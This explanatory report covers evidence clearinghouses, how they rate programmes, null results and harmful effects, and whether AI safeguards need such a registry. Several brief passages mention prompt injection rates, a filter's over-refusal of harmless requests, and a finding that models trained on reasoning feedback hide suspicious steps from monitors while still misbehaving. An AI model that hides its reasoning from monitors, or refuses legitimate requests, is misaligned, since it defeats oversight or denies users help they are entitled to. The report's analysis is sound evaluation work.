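# Public Registries of Tested AI Safety Measures, Including Failures and Adverse Effects

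## What evidence registries are, and why AI safeguards might need one

An evidence clearinghouse is a public body or website that reviews studies of programmes and publishes a rating for each one. In the United States, federal agencies, universities and foundations run clearinghouses for education, crime prevention, child welfare and public health. A school district considering a reading programme can look up whether anyone has tested it, how sound the tests were, and whether pupils who took part ended up reading better than similar pupils who did not. Some clearinghouses also list programmes that failed, and some mark those that left people worse off.

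No comparable record seems to exist for AI safeguards, the technical and organisational measures meant to reduce harm from AI systems. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, for example, is a deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer. The bank could add a filter that blocks suspicious messages, a second model that monitors the answers, or a rule that a member of staff approves every payment. To choose among them, it can read vendors' product pages, research papers and developers' reports on their own models. But it has nowhere to look up which of these measures have been tested, by whom, against what kind of misuse, and with what result. Public databases list AI risks and proposed safeguards, but none of the known ones rates a safeguard's measured effect.

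Tests of AI safeguards are also scarce. The International AI Safety Report is a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that draws on more than 100 experts. In its *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain". They attributed this to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods for judging how safeguards perform in real use over time. Developers also release models faster than anyone can test the safeguards under realistic conditions. Limited disclosure adds to the problem. The update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under an international scheme. Few disclosed their full methods, and few checked systematically whether the controls they documented matched what happened in practice.

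The update does contain one measure that covers many models. AI developers have reported how often "prompt injection" (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeds against their new releases. The rate has been falling, but attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. This measure is useful, but it describes whole models, so a deployer cannot tell from it which safeguard lowered the rate, or by how much.

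Three months later, the full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), repeated the finding in firmer terms. It named the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge, and added that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. Its summary table, which briefly describes the strengths and weaknesses of 17 technical safeguards, is probably the nearest thing to what the bank is looking for. For instance, it describes content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but says they need a lot of computing power and are open to some attacks. The table has no grades or effect sizes, so the bank could not use it to rank a filter against a monitor.

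The United Nations' more recent *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, counts dozens of governance instruments already in use to embed ethics and human rights in AI systems, but finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. The panel describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as embryonic. The finding about effectiveness concerns governance instruments in general, so it supports the earlier finding about technical safeguards but does not extend it.

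A registry could show which safeguards nobody has tested, though people would still have to run those tests. It could also keep the results of the tests that people do run, including the disappointing ones, where a deployer can find them.

### Four kinds of public record

"Registry" is used loosely for any public, structured record. At least four kinds of record go by that name or a similar one, and they differ in what each entry describes.

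Each entry in an evidence clearinghouse is an intervention with a rating. In CrimeSolutions, which the US Department of Justice runs, the entry for a young offenders programme, for example, includes a rating of whether the programme works and the studies behind that rating. If a clearinghouse for AI safeguards existed, the bank's filter would have a similar entry.

In a study register, researchers file an entry for each study before they know the results. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, is the best-known example. Because the entry states what the researchers plan to measure, a reader can later notice that a trial ended and no results came out, or that the published paper reports a different outcome from the planned one. The bank would learn from such a register that somebody is testing the filter, but would have to wait for the results.

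The AI Incident Database collects reports of cases in which AI systems hurt people or nearly did, with one entry per event. If a chatbot talked a customer into a fraudulent transfer despite a safety filter, the case might end up there. Bengio and colleagues note that both California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now cover incident reporting. Incident databases rarely record how many conversations went without a problem, so they cannot yield a failure rate, and they contain even less about the harms that a safeguard prevented.

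A model registry lists AI systems. China's internet regulator, for example, publishes the names of generative AI services that have completed its filing procedure. An entry establishes that a service exists and who provides it, but not whether the safeguards around it work.

Only the clearinghouse is designed to compare interventions, but it depends on the others. The clearinghouse reviews studies, and a study register makes it harder for those with unwelcome results to go unreported. Incident records can point to harms that the studies did not test for.

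### A short history of clearinghouses

The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, set up the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002. It was meant to summarise what high-quality research had found about teaching programmes, so that educators would not have to judge the studies themselves.

Criminal justice followed nine years later, when the Department of Justice launched CrimeSolutions in June 2011. The site rated more than 150 programmes as "effective", "promising" or "no effects". According to Police Magazine's *DOJ's CrimeSolutions.gov Rates Justice Programs* (2011), it was part of a wider initiative, begun in 2009, to improve the department's evidence and use it in decisions about programmes and policy. At launch, the scale had no separate class for programmes that made things worse.

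By then other bodies were rating programmes too, each on its own scale. The top rating was "model" at one clearinghouse, "top tier" at another and "positive" at a third. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Results First Clearinghouse Database* converted the ratings of nine national clearinghouses to a common scale, without Pew reviewing any programmes itself. It gave each programme one of five colours, with an extra class for programmes whose research was too weak to judge.

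| Results First class | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rated | Green | Positive impact, on the most rigorous evidence |
| Second-highest rated | Yellow | Positive impact, on high-quality evidence |
| Mixed effects | Blue | High-quality studies point in different directions |
| No effects | Grey | High-quality evidence shows no difference from the comparison group |
| Negative effects | Red | High-quality evidence shows a worse outcome |
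| Insufficient evidence | None | Research not rigorous enough to determine impact |

The database held 3,155 programmes at its last update under Pew, on 19 November 2021. Pew then handed it to Pennsylvania State University, whose undated page *Results First Clearinghouse Database* gives a count of 2,400.

Where a clearinghouse rates a programme separately on several outcomes, the database shows the best rating, so a programme with one positive outcome and one flat outcome appears green. A grey programme may be harmful, because some of the original scales put programmes with no effect and programmes with harmful effects in the same class. Pew also used the phrase "evidence-based" unusually, applying it to every programme with a colour, including red, reasoning that rigorous studies had established what the programme does. Many people in the field reserve the phrase for programmes that work.

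### How a study measures an effect

Clearinghouses look for studies with a sound comparison group because an outcome means very little on its own. If 1.2 per cent of the bank chatbot's conversations contain a harmful answer after the filter is added, nobody can tell whether the filter helped unless they know what the figure would have been without it.

A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the intervention at random. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the bank's software randomly assigns 10,000 conversations to use the filter and 10,000 to go without it. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything except the filter, including characteristics nobody recorded. Harmful answers appear in 200 of the unfiltered conversations and 120 of the filtered ones.

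In a quasi-experiment, the groups form without random assignment, and the researchers try to make them comparable afterwards. The bank might switch the filter on in its mobile app and leave it off on its website, then match conversations by topic and type of customer. This is often cheaper and sometimes the only option, but the matching can miss differences that distort the result. If app users are more inclined to test the chatbot's limits, for example, the filter will look worse than it is. A simple before-and-after count is weaker still, and Pew, in its notes on the ratings, classes it among the designs that lack a valid comparison group.

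An effect size expresses the difference an intervention makes on a scale that allows comparison between studies. In the trial above, the rate of harmful answers falls from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent, which is a drop of 0.8 percentage points, or 40 per cent of the original rate. For outcomes that people measure as scores, such as reading tests, researchers usually divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

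effect size = (average with the programme − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If pupils in a programme average 105 points, the comparison group averages 102 and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. The same calculation works for a test marked out of 40 or out of 800, so studies that used different tests can be compared.

A second batch of 20,000 conversations would give slightly different counts by chance. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. Researchers calculate a 95 per cent interval using a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true value 95 times in 100. For the bank's trial, the interval around the drop of 0.8 points runs from about 0.45 to 1.15 points. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, which would be false if one attacker opened several hundred of them.

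Statistical significance is a yes-or-no test on the same data. Researchers calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the filter did nothing. By convention, they call a result significant if that probability is below 5 per cent. Here it is below 1 in 100,000. A significant effect may still be too small to matter. With a million conversations in each group, a fall from 2.00 to 1.95 per cent would be significant, but few banks would pay for a filter with so small an effect.

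### Four results that are easy to confuse

The same filter can separate null results, negative effects, adverse effects and a lack of evidence. A registry that merges any two of these will mislead its users.

Suppose the trial finds 200 harmful answers without the filter and 196 with it. This is a null result, meaning that the study detects no effect. The interval runs from a rise of about 0.35 percentage points to a fall of about 0.43, so the bank can be fairly confident that the filter makes little difference. Now suppose a much smaller trial, with 500 conversations in each group, finds 10 harmful answers without the filter and 6 with it. The rates, 2.0 and 1.2 per cent, are the same as in the successful trial, but this is also a null result because the interval is wide enough to include both a modest rise in harmful answers and their near disappearance. The large trial gives the bank a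 reason to drop the filter, while the small one gives it a reason to run a bigger trial. The registry should record the interval next to the verdict, because an entry of "no effect" for both trials would hide this difference.

A negative effect means that the intervention made its intended outcome worse. For example, the filtered group might produce 260 harmful answers, compared with 200 in the unfiltered group, perhaps because customers whose messages are blocked reword them until they pass the filter. That increase is too large to attribute to chance. A possible real case involves AI models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which developers can monitor for signs of trouble. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that training a model on feedback about its written reasoning may remove the suspicious steps from the text while the undesired outputs continue,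 leaving less for the monitor to detect.

An adverse effect is any harm that an intervention causes, including harm to outcomes it was never meant to change. Every negative effect is adverse, but an intervention can also succeed at its intended task and do harm elsewhere. The filter that cut harmful answers from 200 to 120 in the earlier trial might also have blocked 300 customers who only wanted to report a stolen card. Specialists call this over-refusal, when a safeguard misjudges harmless requests and rejects them. The filter would still earn a top rating on its intended outcome. The Results First scale has a colour for programmes that worsen an outcome the studies measured, but no separate mark for side effects, and a programme rated green may have side effects that nobody measured.

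A measure lacks evidence when it has not had a usable test. The vendor might announce that the filter blocked 5,000 messages in its first month, but that figure doesn't show how many of those messages would have led to a harmful answer or how many came from people with stolen cards. Results First would put a programme with this kind of support under "insufficient evidence" and give it no colour. That rating means only that nobody knows whether the programme works, though readers easily mistake it for a failure. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that most measures meant to help society withstand AI-related harm, from media literacy programmes to tools that detect AI-generated content, have little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context.

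## How a clearinghouse turns studies into a rating

A clearinghouse rates a programme by judging how far to trust the studies of it and what those studies found. CrimeSolutions (2020) presents these as two scales, strength of evidence and effectiveness, and a programme's rating depends on both. In 2025 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, replaced the site's scoring method. It has described the new method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the arithmetic.

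Staff make several decisions before calculating a rating. According to CrimeSolutions' *How We Rate Programs*, a study qualifies only if it has a comparison group, measures at least one behaviour and appeared in 2000 or later. A senior researcher picks the outcomes to rate and the most rigorous qualifying studies, based on factors such as sample size and the evaluator's independence. At least two trained reviewers then score those studies. Historically, only about 2 in every 100 articles that staff examined led to a rating, and staff put on hold a fifth of the programmes they identified. A programme's absence from the site is therefore not evidence that it failed.

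### Scoring the quality of the studies

CrimeSolutions' *Calculating Outcome-Based Program Ratings* divides the scoring into four phases. In the first, reviewers score each study from 0 to 3 based on three tests.

The most important test is methodology, which asks whether the reviewer can be reasonably certain that the programme caused the change. A study must pass every item on a list, and it scores 0 if it fails any of them. For example, the groups must not differ in ways that would explain the result, the outcome measure must be valid, and the analysis must account for differences at the start. Where relevant, the researchers must also have checked whether crime moved to the next street.

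A study with sound methodology scores 1 and can gain a point on each of the other two tests. The first is of the conceptual framework, for which reviewers need a full description of the programme and a sound reason to expect it to work. The second is of fidelity, which is whether staff delivered the programme as its developers designed it. Reviewers want qualitative or quantitative records of delivery and don't accept anecdotes.

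Fidelity matters most when a study finds no effect. If a mentoring programme calls for weekly meetings but the mentors came only once a month, a null result shows only that monthly mentoring made no detectable difference. A null result for the bank's chatbot filter would be similarly limited if engineers had accidentally left the filter off for half the conversations in the trial.

In the second phase, reviewers average the scores, giving randomised trials a weight of 1 and quasi-experiments a weight of 0.75:

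average quality = sum of (score × weight) ÷ sum of weights

In the agency's example, a randomised trial scores 3 and two quasi-experiments score 2 and 1. The weighted average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.75 + 0.75), or 5.25 ÷ 2.5, which is 2.10. Without the weights, it would be 2.0.

The discount for quasi-experiments has no effect when a programme has only one study, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. A lone quasi-experiment with a score of 3 therefore averages 3.0, the same as a randomised trial with that score. The number of participants does not affect the average.

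### Pooling the effects

The third phase deals with studies that measure the same outcome several times. In the agency's example, the first study reports four effect sizes for arrests: 0.23, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.64. Entering all four would give this study more influence than a study with one measure, and would make the result look more precise than it is, because the four figures come from the same study. Reviewers therefore use their average, 0.35.

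They also need the variance of that average. Variance is a measure of uncertainty, and its square root, the standard error, determines the width of the confidence interval. Averaging four independent measurements would reduce the uncertainty a great deal, while averaging four measurements that always rise and fall together would not reduce it at all. Reviewers rarely know how closely the measures are related, so the agency assumes a perfect correlation. The variance is then the square of the average standard error:

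((0.193 + 0.151 + 0.228 + 0.211) ÷ 4)² = 0.038

If the agency had assumed no correlation, the variance would have been about 0.010. The agency calls its assumption conservative, and the assumption does make a positive rating harder to earn. But it also makes a harmful effect less likely to reach significance and a useful programme more likely to get a null result.

In the fourth phase, reviewers pool the studies, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance so that more precise studies count for more. The second study in the example has an effect size of 0.20 and a variance of 0.067:

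pooled effect = (0.35 ÷ 0.038 + 0.20 ÷ 0.067) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.038 + 1 ÷ 0.067) = 12.20 ÷ 41.24 = 0.296

The variance of the pooled effect is 1 ÷ 41.24, or 0.024, and the standard error is 0.156. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pooled effect, from −0.009 to 0.601. Because the interval includes zero, the effect is not statistically significant.

Those figures come from the agency's tables. In its running text, the agency works through the same example with variances of 0.037 and 0.047 and reaches the opposite conclusion. It also says that the resulting interval includes zero, which is wrong. The discrepancy between the tables and the text looks like a copying error, but it shows how little it takes to change a result. The last row below, which is not the agency's, combines the first variance from the tables with the second from the text.

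| Source of the variances | Study 1 | Study 2 | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's tables | 0.038 | 0.067 | 0.296 | −0.009 to 0.601 | No |
| Agency's running text | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.284 | 0.002 to 0.566 | Yes |
| One from each | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.283 | −0.001 to 0.567 | No |

The largest of the three effects is not significant, while a slightly smaller one is. The second and third rows differ only by 0.001 in one variance, about the reduction the first study would get by recruiting 3 per cent more people. The assumption about correlation matters just as much. If the agency had assumed a correlation of 0.85 instead of 1, the result in its tables would have been significant too.

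### From scores to a verdict

The agency then combines the pooled effect with the average quality.

| Rating | Pooled effect | Effects in individual studies | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Positive and significant | None negative | Greater than 2.1 |
| Promising | Positive and significant | None negative | Less than 2.1 |
| Ineffective | Not significant | No condition | Greater than 2.1 |
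| Negative Effect | Negative and significant | No condition | Greater than 2.1 |
| Inconclusive Evidence | Any outcome that fits none of the above | | |

If the studies in the arrest example had an average quality of 2.2, the programme would be rated Ineffective at reducing arrests using the variances in the agency's tables, but Effective using those in the running text. The scale has no intermediate class for high-quality evidence that falls just short of significance, so a tiny change in precision moves the programme from one end of the scale to the other.

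"Ineffective" is a poor description of the result in the tables. The best estimate is a benefit of 0.296, and the interval runs from almost no effect to a benefit twice that size. As with the bank's small trial, a bigger study is needed. But the rules don't take the width of the interval into account, so this result gets the same label as a precise estimate of zero. They also set no minimum size for a positive effect, so a measure with a trivial benefit could be rated Effective if the study were very large.

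The quality threshold also has a gap. An Effective rating requires an average above 2.1 and a Promising rating requires an average below 2.1, so neither covers an average of exactly 2.1. The three studies in the agency's example have exactly that average. Their outcome would be rated Inconclusive Evidence, the class for outcomes that fit no other, however large the benefit.

*How We Rate Programs*, dated the same day in August 2025, has different rules. An Effective rating requires at least half of the studies to be high quality and at least one to have the highest possible score. A study is high quality only if it passes all three tests. Only one of the three studies in the example does, so a significant benefit would lead to a Promising rating. But on the other page, a score of 2 is called "high". By that definition, two of the three studies are high quality and the rating would be Effective.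 The same three studies could therefore lead to a rating of Inconclusive, Promising or Effective, depending on the page and the definition.

The pages also differ on negative results. One rules out a positive rating if any individual effect is negative, while the other does so only if the negative effect is significant. A small study with an effect of −0.01, which could easily be chance, would block the rating under the stricter rule. Reviewers enter their scores into an online instrument that does the calculation, but an outsider cannot tell from these pages which rules it applies.

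Both sets of rules set a lower standard of evidence for positive results than for null or harmful ones. Weaker studies can earn a Promising rating if their results are positive, but they leave the outcome inconclusive if their results are null. This is reasonable for null results, because without evidence of fidelity nobody knows whether the programme failed or staff failed to deliver it. The case for treating harmful results this way is much less clear.

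### Why CrimeSolutions began rating outcomes separately

Until 2025, CrimeSolutions gave each programme a single rating. According to its *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025*, a senior researcher chose up to three studies, and reviewers put each into one of five classes based on its rigour and results. A table then converted the combination of classes into a rating. For instance, a programme was rated Effective if one rigorous study had a positive result and another had a null result, but a second null result reduced the rating to Promising. This amounted to counting studies, with no extra weight for larger ones.

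Reviewers had to put each study in a single class, even if it measured several outcomes. If mentoring reduced arrests but had no detectable effect on drug use, they had to decide which result better represented the study. The Trace (2021), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported researchers' complaints that the ratings were too rigid for mixed evidence. One disputed case was One Summer Plus, a summer jobs programme in Chicago. The economist Jennifer Doleac suggested that the site should mark such programmes as needing more research instead of calling them ineffective. The agency replied that parts of the One Summer Plus study had not reached its threshold for significance.

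Three years later the agency accepted much of this criticism. It had held a public seminar, surveyed visitors to the site and tested new ways of presenting results. CrimeSolutions (2024) identified the treatment of mixed outcomes as the most significant issue to emerge from this work. The agency hoped that rating each outcome separately would make the process less subjective and stop null results from hiding positive ones. The mentoring programme could now be rated Effective for arrests and Ineffective for drug use, which is more useful to a police department that mainly wants fewer arrests.

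Rating each outcome separately also gives a programme more chances to succeed by luck. A useless programme has about a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such benefit is about 22 per cent. Real outcomes usually overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the published rules include no correction for the number of outcomes. A single Effective rating is therefore weaker evidence if the reviewers rated many other outcomes.

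The site now contains ratings from both methods. Nancy La Vigne, then the agency's director, expected the new reviews of more than 700 programmes to take several years and said that some programmes might keep their old ratings permanently (La Vigne, 2024). Wheeler (2025), who has reviewed programmes for the site, reports in *I scraped the Crime solutions site* that the agency has since cut funding for the contractor that ran the reviews. The cut makes it more likely that many old ratings will stay.

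Ratings can also change without new evidence. HSToday, a security news site, reported that the Department of Justice had removed three ratings after earlier refinements to the scoring, including those for a public surveillance project in Schenectady and a gang reduction programme in Richmond, Virginia. The department had concluded that the existing studies no longer supported a rating or would not have passed its current screening.

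### The standards of the What Works Clearinghouse

The education clearinghouse introduced earlier handles this task differently. Version 5.0 of its handbook, the current edition, rates the research and the programme's effectiveness separately and never combines the two ratings (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022). A study can therefore have the highest research rating and still show nothing about whether the programme works.

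For the research rating, reviewers first check that the outcome measure is reliable and does not favour the pupils in the programme, as a vocabulary test would if it used words that only they had practised. Reviewers then look for confounding factors, which are differences between the groups that nobody can separate from the programme. For example, if one school uses a reading programme and two others do not, any difference in results might come from the first school's head teacher. A study with a flaw like this fails, however many pupils took part.

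The study's design then sets the highest rating it can get. A randomised trial can meet the standards "without reservations", while a quasi-experiment can at best meet them "with reservations", and only if its groups were similar at the start or the researchers adjusted for the differences.

A trial can lose its top rating through attrition, which is the loss of participants before researchers measure the outcome. Suppose a reading programme has no effect, and 100 pupils in the programme and 100 outside it would each, as a group, average 100 points on the final test. If 20 weak readers who would have averaged 85 leave the programme before the test, the remaining 80 average 103.75, while the comparison group still averages 100. With a standard deviation of 15, the programme appears to have an effect size of 0.25. The clearinghouse therefore limits both the overall loss and the difference in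 losses between the groups. A trial that exceeds these limits can at best meet the standards with reservations.

To rate effectiveness, reviewers group related outcomes into domains and pool the results within each domain, using the same kind of weighting as CrimeSolutions. The ratings include three tiers of positive evidence, which the clearinghouse took from federal education rules.

| Effectiveness rating | Pooled effect | Source of most of the statistical weight | Sites and participants |
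|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (Tier 1) | Positive and significant | Findings without reservations | Several sites, at least 350 people |
| Moderate (Tier 2) | Positive and significant | Findings with reservations | Several sites, at least 350 people |
| Promising (Tier 3) | Positive and significant | Either | One site, or too few people for a higher tier |
| Uncertain effects | Not significant, or significance unknown | No condition | No condition |
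| Negative effects | Negative and significant | No condition | No condition |

A report that combines all the eligible studies of a programme can also reach Tier 2 with as few as 20 people, if most of the weight comes from findings without reservations and the studies cover several sites.

The third column corrects a weakness in the CrimeSolutions method. A programme might have a randomised trial of 60 people that scores 3 and a quasi-experiment of 6,000 people that scores 1, both with positive effects. Its average quality on CrimeSolutions would be 3.75 ÷ 1.75, or 2.14, high enough for an Effective rating. But nearly all of the pooled effect would come from the weaker study, because it is much larger. The What Works Clearinghouse links quality to statistical weight, so this programme could not get above Tier 2 there.

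Its label for null results, "uncertain effects", is also better. It fairly describes an interval from −0.009 to 0.601, though it would be too cautious for a large study that had ruled out any useful benefit.

The handbook also tightened two rules that had favoured programmes. Under the previous edition, a study received the highest effectiveness rating that any of its main findings had earned. Reviewers now combine the findings in each domain, so one good result cannot outweigh several that show little or no effect. When rating a single study in a domain with plenty of independent tests, they also exclude measures that the programme developer or the study's authors created, because such measures can produce different effect sizes. But the clearinghouse still lists a study or report under its best domain, even if the effects in the others are uncertain.

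CrimeSolutions is stricter than the What Works Clearinghouse in one respect, because it counts fidelity towards a study's quality. The Clearinghouse's research rating mainly reflects whether the programme, as pupils received it, caused the result, so a well-run trial of a badly delivered programme could meet its standards without reservations.

The What Works Clearinghouse's future is uncertain. Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025) reported that it was among the projects whose contracts the government had cancelled. Reviews have continued, however. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) counted 271 new ones between October and early February, and the clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) introduced a pilot that uses language models in the review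 process. A review of the institute has since recommended limiting the clearinghouse to practice guides and similar tools for teachers. The Department of Education has not committed to doing so, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026).

### What a rating leaves out

A confidence interval covers uncertainty about the effect in the places studied, not in a new city with different police, schools or budgets. CrimeSolutions tells users that results may vary elsewhere with resources, implementation and focus. In a report on its own future, the Institute of Education Sciences (2026) similarly said that programmes are hard to move from one area to another because nobody can exactly duplicate the conditions in which they succeeded. It proposed that several states jointly test their own versions of the same policy to learn how the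 effect varies as well as its average.

The What Works Clearinghouse's requirement for several sites helps a little, but two schools in the same district satisfy it. CrimeSolutions advises that agencies may need to adapt a programme to their own goals. An agency that does so is using an untested version, even though the rating depended partly on proof that staff had followed the original design.

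Ratings usually describe an average across everyone in the study, which can hide differences between groups. A programme that helps first-time offenders but makes repeat offenders worse may still have a positive average. CrimeSolutions does not accept studies that report results only for subgroups. The What Works Clearinghouse normally treats subgroup results as supplementary. They cannot earn one of the three positive tiers on their own unless reviewers have chosen that group as the subject of a wider review. These rules prevent researchers from searching through subgroups until one shows a benefit. They also mean that a school with many pupils learning English may find nothing about them in the headline rating.

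Ratings also tend not to reflect how long an effect lasts. The What Works Clearinghouse generally uses the measurement closest to the end of the programme, so a programme can get a top rating even if its benefit disappears a year later.

Neither clearinghouse considers cost in its ratings. CrimeSolutions lists a programme's costs when it has them, and the What Works Clearinghouse leaves cost reporting to a separate set of research principles. Two tutoring programmes with the same effect size could therefore share a rating even if one costs $50 per pupil and the other $5,000. A school district would have to find the prices itself and work out what else it could buy with the difference.

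## How registries rate programmes that cause harm

Some programmes leave the people in them worse off, and Scared Straight is a well-documented example. It began in the 1970s, when prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey tried to frighten visiting teenagers out of committing crimes with an aggressive talk about prison life, often including exaggerated stories of rape and murder. In 1979 a television documentary reported that 16 of 17 teenagers who attended had stayed out of trouble for three months, and more than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme. It was also cheap, with a version in Maryland costing less than a dollar per participant.

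The documentary had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Between 1967 and 1992, researchers in eight states reported nine trials that compared young people who visited a prison with others who received no programme. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) pooled the seven trials that reported how many people in each group reoffended.

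| Trial | Young people | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11 to 12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61 to 3.77) |
| Michigan, 1979 | 227 | Not given | Not given | 1.05 (0.54 to 2.07) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44 to 2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | 160 | 36–39% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57 to 3.83) |
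| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65 to 18.02) |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86 to 5.09) |
| Pooled | | | | 1.72 (1.13 to 2.62) |

The odds of reoffending are the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who do not. The odds ratio divides the visitors' odds by the other group's, so a ratio above 1 means the visitors did worse. If 30 per cent of teenagers would have reoffended without a visit, the pooled ratio implies about 42 per cent would reoffend after one.

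All seven ratios are above 1, but only those from the first Michigan trial and the New Jersey trial are significant, so each of the other five would look like a null result on its own. The New Jersey trial was seriously flawed because three of the eleven agencies that referred young people did not assign them properly. Without that trial, the pooled ratio falls to 1.47, with an interval of 1.03 to 2.11, which is still evidence of harm, but only barely. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a parallel edition of the review, gives the same result. Both editions put the number of participants in the nine trials at 946, but the sizes listed for the individual trials add up to 1,106. The difference equals the size of the Texas trial, so the total probably omits it.

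These findings did little to stop the visits. The first Michigan result appeared in an internal report that barely discussed it, years before the New Jersey programme began. After the California trial, officials ended the evaluation but kept the programme, which was still running when Petrosino and colleagues updated their review. In 2003, a year after the review was first published, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up a programme with prison tours for pupils at risk of offending. By the time of the update, a television series from the producer of the original documentary had become the highest-rated show in its channel's history. Prison staff told the reviewers that the research did not apply to their own programmes.

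### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Much gentler programmes can also cause harm. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician at Harvard, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to test whether a friendly adult could steer boys away from crime. His staff sorted 650 boys from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities into matched pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to attend summer camps and advised their families. Wartime shortages later forced the staff to reduce the study to 253 pairs (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*).

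In the first two follow-ups, the programme seemed neither to help nor to harm the boys. By 1948, 96 of the boys with counsellors and 92 of the others had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 and 95 respectively had convictions for serious crimes. Neither difference was significant. In the late 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in middle age. Those who had had counsellors were more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have low-status jobs and to have died before the age of 35. Among men with at least one conviction, those who had had counsellors were also more likely to have several. Yet McCord noted in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) that the men's own accounts suggested the programme had helped them.

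The programme had closed in 1945, but individual counselling for children at risk was becoming a prominent part of social work, and McCord's results alarmed many of the people who provided it. Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* describes the resistance she met.

Some of the evidence for harm has since weakened. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) traced 488 of the 506 men and found that 446 had died. Eighteen men in the counselled group and 14 in the other had died before the age of 40. In the matched pairs, the counselled men's risk of dying that young was 1.15 times that of the others, with an interval from 0.55 to 2.43. This is a null result, but the interval is too wide to rule out substantial harm. The researchers had not yet reported on crime in old age.

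The groups may also have been slightly unequal from the start. For example, the father was absent in 31 per cent of the counselled boys' families and 23 per cent of the other boys' families. The 2022 profile cites an analysis of 20 such characteristics. The differences were small, but 19 favoured the boys without counsellors. This imbalance could account for part of a modest harm. A registry that followed the latest results would have listed the programme as ineffective in 1948, harmful after 1978 and, at least for early death, uncertain after 2019.

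### A separate class for harm

Until 2025, CrimeSolutions put harmful programmes in the same class as ineffective ones, "no effects", so neither case would have stood out. CrimeSolutions' *Evidence Continuum* now has a separate class for harmful programmes, "Negative Effects".

The distinction between ineffective and harmful programmes matters because people often have other reasons to keep a programme that doesn't work. Supporters of prison visits, for instance, argue that the prisoners who give the talks benefit. That might justify a cheap programme with no effect on teenagers, but Petrosino and colleagues point out that the argument assumes the visits don't harm the teenagers. A county official cannot check that assumption using the old ratings still on the site.

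CrimeSolutions would not place Scared Straight in the new class through its ordinary programme reviews, because all nine trials predate the cut-off of 2000. It also rates "practices", which are general types of programme, using meta-analyses that pool many studies. A practice rating is better suited to this kind of harm, since most of the individual trials were too small to show it.

### Two burdens of proof

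Under its published scoring rules, CrimeSolutions gives a programme a Negative Effect rating only if the pooled effect is significant and negative and the average study quality is above 2.1 out of 3. Each study's quality score is a whole number, so a programme with only one study needs a 3.

A programme would be rated Promising if its only study were a quasi-experiment with a quality score of 2, an effect size of 0.30 in the programme's favour and a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. If the same study had found an effect of −0.30, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.10, the programme would be rated Inconclusive. The registry therefore recommends a programme when a study finds benefit but gives no warning when equally strong evidence shows harm.

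This rule would have applied to the first Michigan trial even without the cut-off date. Its report described no part of the programme except the prison tours, so the study would have lost the point for a full description and scored at most 2. The rating would have been Inconclusive, even though 43 per cent of the visitors reoffended, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

Child welfare agencies use the rating scale of the California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse for Child Welfare (CEBC), on which a lower number means better evidence of benefit.

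| Level | Label | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-Supported by Research Evidence | At least two rigorous randomised trials in ordinary practice settings show that the programme is better than an appropriate comparison, and in at least one the effect lasts a year or more after the programme ends |
| 2 | Supported by Research Evidence | One such trial, with an effect that lasts at least six months |
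| 3 | Promising Research Evidence | One study with some form of control group shows a benefit, or shows that the programme is better than a suitable alternative or as good as one rated 1 to 3 |
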